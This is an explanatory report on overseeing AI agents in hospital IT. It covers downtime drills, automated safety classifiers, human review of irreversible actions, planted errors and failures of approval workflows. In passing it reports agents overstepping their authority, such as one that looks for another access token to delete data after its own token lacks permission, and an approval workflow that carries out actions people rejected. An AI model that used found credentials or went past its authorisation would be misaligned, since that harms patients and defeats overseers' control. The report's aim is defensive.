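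Written procedures often fail in a real outage. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (2018), Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 safety reports connected with outages of these record systems. In 46 per cent, staff had not followed the downtime procedures or the hospital had none. In 28 per cent, the procedures worked. Staff tend to file reports when something goes wrong, so these figures probably exaggerate how often the procedures fail.

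A drill can reveal that the printed charts are two days old, or that the printer depends on the server that is down. It also lets managers measure how long the takeover takes. There is little evidence on whether drills reduce harm to patients in real outages, partly because serious outages are rare and differ from one another.

### What a fallback mode needs

Every change of mode needs an alert that is hard to miss and continues until someone acknowledges it. The normal display should change too, because people keep reading it after the alert stops. Announcing minor changes just as loudly would bring back the problem of too many prompts, so only changes that affect what people must do should interrupt them.

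The announcement should also cover what has failed, what still works and what to do first. On flight 447, a useful message might have been: "Airspeed unreliable. Stall protection off. Engines and controls working. Hold pitch and power." The hospital's version could be: "Storage agent stopped. No deletions running. Ward records working. Disk full in about three hours." A system can't always detect its own failure, so the hospital also needs a separate monitor that raises an alarm if the agent stops reporting.

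The time allowed for takeover should be based on tests with the people who will be on duty, including the night shift and those who respond slowly. If they can't take over in time, the hospital has to provide more warning, keep simpler automation running for longer, or make the system stop by itself, because telling staff to be more alert won't fix the problem.

People have to rehearse the fallback, but nobody knows how often they need to do it. US government guidance on electronic health records recommends an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year. This recommendation doesn't seem to rest on any trial comparing different intervals, though it sounds sensible. A single drill also reaches only the staff on that shift.

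A simple model shows why the interval matters. Suppose everyone can use the fallback properly just after a drill, and the share who still can after *t* months is *e*^(−*t*/*τ*), where a larger *τ* means that people forget more slowly. With a drill every *T* months, the average share who are ready is

(*τ*/*T*) × (1 − *e*^(−*T*/*τ*))

If *τ* is 24 months, a yearly drill keeps an average of 79 per cent of staff ready. If *τ* is six months, a yearly drill keeps only 43 per cent ready, and the hospital would need a drill every three months to reach 79 per cent. No published study seems to have measured *τ* for downtime procedures or for taking over from an AI agent.

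In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Robert Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise CPR every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly gave excellent chest compressions and breaths, compared with 26, 21 and 15 per cent in the three-, six- and twelve-month groups. About a third of participants dropped out, and resuscitation is largely a physical skill, so the best interval for practising for an AI outage could be quite different.

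A similar trial could randomly assign hospital wards to a downtime drill every month, every three months or once a year. After a year, researchers would hold a surprise outage exercise on each ward, with a copy of the records and simulated patients. They would measure how long staff took to find the right chart, and how many doses they missed or got wrong. The trial should include staff who joined after the last drill, since they may be on duty when the real system fails.

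## Combining the four measures in one team: a worked design

*Stanford Health Care adopts agentic AI as 'digital teammate'* (Tsering, 2025) describes a hospital IT team whose agents prepare and validate firewall changes, and sometimes make them, on a system of more than 200,000 devices. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28 per cent of organisations already had agents in production. In the same survey, 72 per cent of health industry leaders said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval, and a hospital can't write an authority list for an agent it doesn't know about. A digital security company commissioned the survey and may benefit from worrying answers.

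In this hypothetical example, the staff who run a hospital's computer systems use an AI agent to clear storage, restart programs and change settings. The agent takes 2,000 actions a day, four of which would do harm if nothing stopped them. That rate, one in 500, is twice the error rate in the earlier deletion example, and a hospital probably wouldn't keep an agent that erred this often. Every count of harm scales with the rate, so at one harmful action in 10,000 each would be a twentieth as large.

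The team also needs to know how many actions can't be undone. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude classified 0.8 per cent of 998,481 actions by customers' agents as irreversible. At that rate, 16 of the hospital's 2,000 actions would be irreversible. Almost half the sample came from software engineering, so the hospital's own share could be quite different.

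| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 2,000 a day | Invented |
| Harmful actions | 4 a day | Invented |
| Irreversible actions | 16 a day | Share measured on other agents |
| Harmful actions that are also irreversible | 1 a day | Invented |
| Catch rate of people who approve everything | 13.6%, or 5% when tired | Measured on paid testers |
| Catch rate of the automated check | 83% or 89% | Measured on coding agents |
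| Harmless actions the check blocks | 0.4% | Measured on coding agents |
| Share of the check's misses that a careful administrator catches | 60% | Invented |

### What gets through

If a person approves every action and catches 13.6 per cent of the harmful ones, about 3.5 harmful actions a day get through. If the person catches only 5 per cent, as testers did after 50 or more prompts, 3.8 get through. Answering the prompts would also take almost 17 hours a day, at half a minute each.

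An automated check that catches 89 per cent of harmful actions lets through about 0.44 a day, and one that catches 83 per cent lets through 0.68, or between three and five a week. The check would also block about eight harmless actions a day. If three in seven blocks reach a person, as in the batch that Trębacz and colleagues describe, the hospital's staff would have to decide roughly five cases a day.

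### Why the layers don't multiply

If a human approver is added to the check, multiplying their miss rates gives the combined rate only if their mistakes are independent. The same is true of two human reviewers. If people miss 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands and the check misses 11 per cent, independence would mean that both miss 9.5 per cent. In Anthropic's tester experiment, the check missed 116 commands, of which the testers stopped six, or about 5 per cent. They would have been expected to stop about 16 if their mistakes were independent of the check's, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap.

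At that rate, a person asked to approve every action, in addition to the check, would stop one extra harmful action every 44 days, after answering about 88,000 prompts. The estimate rests on six commands, so the true number of prompts could be half as large or almost three times as large, but either way this would be a poor use of a technician's time.

Overlap like this arises when some bad requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half are obvious and half are well disguised, and that a reviewer and a check each catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 30 per cent of the disguised ones. Each misses 40 per cent overall, so multiplying the two miss rates gives an estimate of 16 per cent getting past both. The actual figure is 25 per cent, nearly all of them disguised, even if the reviewer and the check don't influence each other.

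The testers habitually approved requests and were working on someone else's project. Their result doesn't show how an attentive expert would perform with three or four requests an hour and time to investigate. Nobody has measured how often such an expert and a check miss the same problems.

The hospital can reduce the overlap by giving the check and the administrator different information. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the results that the agent's tools return, which protects it from malicious instructions hidden in them. But a similar check at the hospital would have no information that a ward had written to a database four minutes earlier. An administrator who reads the server's log would know, and so could catch a mistake that the check can't detect.

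### Careful review of a short list

The hospital therefore runs the check on every action and reserves human review for the 16 irreversible ones. These reviews take five minutes each, or 80 minutes a day. Staff also have to settle five blocks, so they answer about 21 requests a day instead of 2,000.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that get through, per day | Irreversible ones among them | Requests a person answers, per day |
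|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves everything, catches 13.6% | 3.5 | 0.86 | 2,000 |
| Person approves everything, catches 5% | 3.8 | 0.95 | 2,000 |
| Check alone, catches 89% | 0.44 | 0.11 | About 5 |
| Check alone, catches 83% | 0.68 | 0.17 | About 5 |
| Check at 83%, then a person who catches 5% of its misses on the short list | 0.67 | 0.16 | About 21 |
| Check at 83%, then a person who catches 60% of its misses on the short list | 0.58 | 0.07 | About 21 |

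Careful review barely changes the total, because most harmful actions never reach the administrator, but it reduces irreversible harm from one case every six days to one every 15. If the administrator overlaps with the check as badly as the testers did, this improvement almost disappears. The case for the human step therefore depends on the 60 per cent success rate, which is a guess. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. Until the hospital has measured its own rate, it should state openly that the figure is an assumption.

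A stricter check on the short list of 16 irreversible actions might prevent as much harm as the administrator does. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, used alone, missed 6.6 per cent of overreaching actions and had a false-alarm rate of 8.5 per cent. At that rate it would needlessly block about 170 actions a day if applied to all 2,000, but only one or two if applied to the short list. Irreversible harm would fall from 0.17 a day to 0.07 even before the administrator's review. The stricter check would probably flag far more than 8.5 per cent of irreversible actions, since they tend to look dangerous, but an administrator reads all 16 anyway, so a few extra warnings would add little work.

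Delaying permanent deletion may help even more. Suppose all the irreversible actions are deletions, the hospital keeps every deleted database on separate storage for 30 days, and the owners notice 90 per cent of wrong deletions in that time. Permanent losses would then fall to one every 59 days with the 83 per cent check alone, and to one every 147 days with both the check and the careful administrator.

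These last figures also come from multiplication, so they are probably too optimistic, because one unusual database could get past every layer for the same reason. For example, an archive that a clinic opens once a year looks unused to the agent, the server's log shows no recent writes, and nobody misses it within 30 days. The hospital should look for such cases, for instance by asking each department what it uses only once a year.

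### How the measures support one another

The authority list keeps the number of requests low enough for careful review. But the check then cuts the share of harmful requests on the short list from one in 16 to about one in 90, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. If one request in 20 is a planted error, the share of bad requests returns to about one in 16. Planted errors therefore help to keep the administrators alert as well as measuring their catch rate, at least until people learn to recognise them.

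With one planted request in 20, the hospital collects 30 results in between five and six weeks. If the administrators catch 18 of them, their measured catch rate is 60 per cent. The approximate margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 0.18

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 78 per cent. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 370 planted errors, or well over a year.

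A rough measurement can still support a useful rule. Suppose the hospital acts whenever the team catches fewer than 15 of 30. If the true rate is still 60 per cent, the rule will raise a false alarm about one time in ten. If the rate has fallen to 40 per cent, the rule will detect the fall about four times in five. This balance seems reasonable, since a needless afternoon of retraining does little harm.

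The action record helps the hospital choose the remedy. If the misses come late in long shifts, the administrators need rest or shorter turns. If they involve one kind of request, such as a quiet change to how long the system keeps data, the team needs training on that kind. The record also gives earlier warnings than planted errors can. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Managers can then act without relying on reviewers to notice their own tiredness.

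Planted requests that go straight to the administrator don't show how well the person and the check work together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns AI developers' own research, proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. The hospital could do this by planting some requests before the check, and the result would include any overlap between the two without a separate estimate. But a check that catches 83 per cent would let only about one planted request in six reach a person, so the hospital would need to plant about 176 to get 30 human answers. It should therefore plant some requests before the check and others after it.

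### Testing whether "no" means no

A catch rate measures how often people reject planted errors, but pressing "Reject" doesn't always stop the action. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested 59 public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. In four of them, the action went ahead after the person pressed "Reject". Three never checked which button was pressed. The fourth followed the path for a rejection but then wrote "Approved" in the record. If a hospital's workflow had this fault, an administrator could reject every planted error and score 100 per cent while every bad deletion went through.

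Approvals can fail too. Deng and colleagues found that CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. In a banking test with a different framework, a person approved a transfer on condition that enough money stayed in reserve. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the transfer still went ahead in all four trials. The hospital could have the same problem if an administrator approved a deletion at ten, a ward began using the database at noon and the deletion ran at two. The approval service should recheck the last write just before it acts.

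Drills therefore have to test the approval service as well as the people. Someone should press "Reject", confirm that the database still exists, then pause and restart the system and check that approved work continues. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such a test becomes an incident if it lets a rejected action change a live system, so the hospital should run these tests on a copy. The author's own approval queue failed an audit of this kind, so the precaution isn't excessive.

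### One deletion from start to finish

Suppose the storage manager asks the agent to free 2 terabytes, and it picks "ward7_test_copy" to delete, which holds a ward's live medication records. The agent's own access token can't delete anything. It might search for another token, as the agent at PocketOS did. Sean Kelly, a doctor and executive at the security company behind the hospital survey, told Bettelheim that health systems should consider a "moat of credentials", which lets an agent do a task only for a set time. With short-lived tokens, any that the agent found would probably have expired, so it would have to send a request.

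The automated check blocks most requests like this one. This time it lets the request through because it treats the manager's wish for more space as consent to delete the database. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors of the same kind.

The approval service then prompts an administrator to say whether the database is in use before it shows the agent's label, "unused". The administrator sees that Ward 7 wrote to the database four minutes ago and phones the ward. A temporary nurse answers and says the ward has no use for test copies. The administrator, who is busy, accepts this and approves the deletion.

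The service takes the database offline and moves it to separate storage instead of erasing it. Within seconds, Ward 7's medication screens fail and a separate monitor raises an alarm. The nurses switch to printed charts, as they did in the last drill. A technician reverses the move in 20 minutes, about as long as it took in rehearsal, and the screens return with no records lost.

The next day the safety officer reads the entry and finds that the case didn't require human judgement. A simple rule in the approval service against deleting any database written to in the past week would have stopped the deletion. The team adds this rule, but it won't protect the clinic's yearly archive, so the next set of planted requests includes a database with no recent writes and a real owner. The team also revises the instruction to phone the ward so that it names the person who can answer for the ward's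 data.

### Where the measures conflict

Drills take staff time away from patients. If 12 IT staff spend two hours on a drill every three months, the hospital uses 96 working hours a year, or about €2,900 at €30 an hour. If 40 wards each send five people to the same drills, that adds 1,600 hours and €48,000 a year. The hospital could hold ward drills less often or at quiet times, but a drill at a quiet time doesn't show whether staff can find the printed charts during a busy medication round.

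Staff may also resent planted errors and timed approvals, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge are a form of workplace surveillance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. An administrator who knows that managers count how often people open the write history can open it without reading it.

Reporting only team figures would protect individuals, but it could hide an administrator who misses most of the planted errors. If four administrators catch 70 per cent and a fifth catches 20 per cent, the team average is 60 per cent, the same as if all five caught 60. The safety officer could look up individual results, but 30 errors shared among five people give only six each, too few to identify the weak reviewer with much confidence. The hospital has to plant more errors, wait longer for results or accept less certainty.

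The rule about rest can also cause trouble. If two administrators share the short list and one takes a break after a run of misses, the other gets twice as many requests. This is manageable with 16 requests a day, but 200 could tire the second person too, so the list has to be short for the rule to work.

### When seconds count

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, so nobody could realistically have stopped it once it started. But the agent could have waited a week for an answer before starting. The hospital's design suits actions like this, which run quickly but can be delayed. In a cockpit, the danger limits how long a decision can wait.

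Suppose an aircraft's collision-avoidance system proposes 1,000 pull-ups over its lifetime, of which 990 are necessary and ten are mistakes. Suppose also that pilots, however careful, can answer an approval prompt in time on only one occasion in ten. If silence counts as refusal, 891 necessary pull-ups never happen, and any of those omissions could be fatal. If silence counts as consent, the prompt can prevent only about one of the ten mistakes.

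People then have to exercise their judgement before the flight. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes a similar arrangement for agents that repair networks without waiting for approval. The agents may take only a narrow set of actions, under continuous monitoring, with automatic reversal if something goes wrong and regular audits afterwards. A crash can't be reversed, so aircraft designers need much stronger evidence from testing. Testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure for the F-16's ground-collision system, which suggests a failure rate below about one in 550, with 95 per cent confidence, in conditions like those tested.

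All four measures still apply, but their content changes. The authority list specifies when the system may act alone and whether the pilot can override it. Pilots train to recognise an intervention and take back control, rather than to review requests. The fallback must start automatically, and the record is used mainly to improve the next version.

Office systems can come under similar time pressure when agents deal with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists among the dangers that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. The hospital could limit its agent to one deletion every ten minutes, which would barely hinder its work and would give people time to react.

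### Evidence from real teams

There seems to be no published field evaluation of a team that uses all four measures. OpenAI (2026) describes perhaps the nearest combination, which it uses for its own coding agents. The agents work within set boundaries, a second agent reviews requests to cross them, and riskier actions require human approval. When a security alert goes off, another AI system reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI gives no figures for how much harm this prevents or how much its reviewers miss, and doesn't mention drills or training.

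Digital Health's *Rotherham NHS FT cuts IT help desk calls by 28% with AI* (2026) reports that self-service and AI agents now handle 41 per cent of IT queries at one English hospital trust. That meaningfully reduces the workload of a small IT team, but the figure doesn't show how often an agent did something wrong or whether anyone noticed.

There is also little research on the human part. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* covered work published up to 28 August 2026 and found no study devoted to how people perform over time alongside a working agent of this kind. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is either controlled studies with artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) is a partial exception, with three months of research on the design of oversight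 work, but it doesn't test a combination like the hospital's. For human approval steps in coding, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* finds some favourable evidence but no strong result.

A useful evaluation would report the harmful actions that each layer caught and the others missed, as *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends for safety checks on networks. The hospital could first test a copy of its systems, running the same planted requests with all the layers on and then with one switched off at a time. If removing the administrator made no difference, the hospital could use those 80 minutes a day for drills or for a longer hold on deleted data.

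It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At 2,000 tasks a day, the difference would be 192 reviews a day, which would overwhelm a team that had planned for 21.
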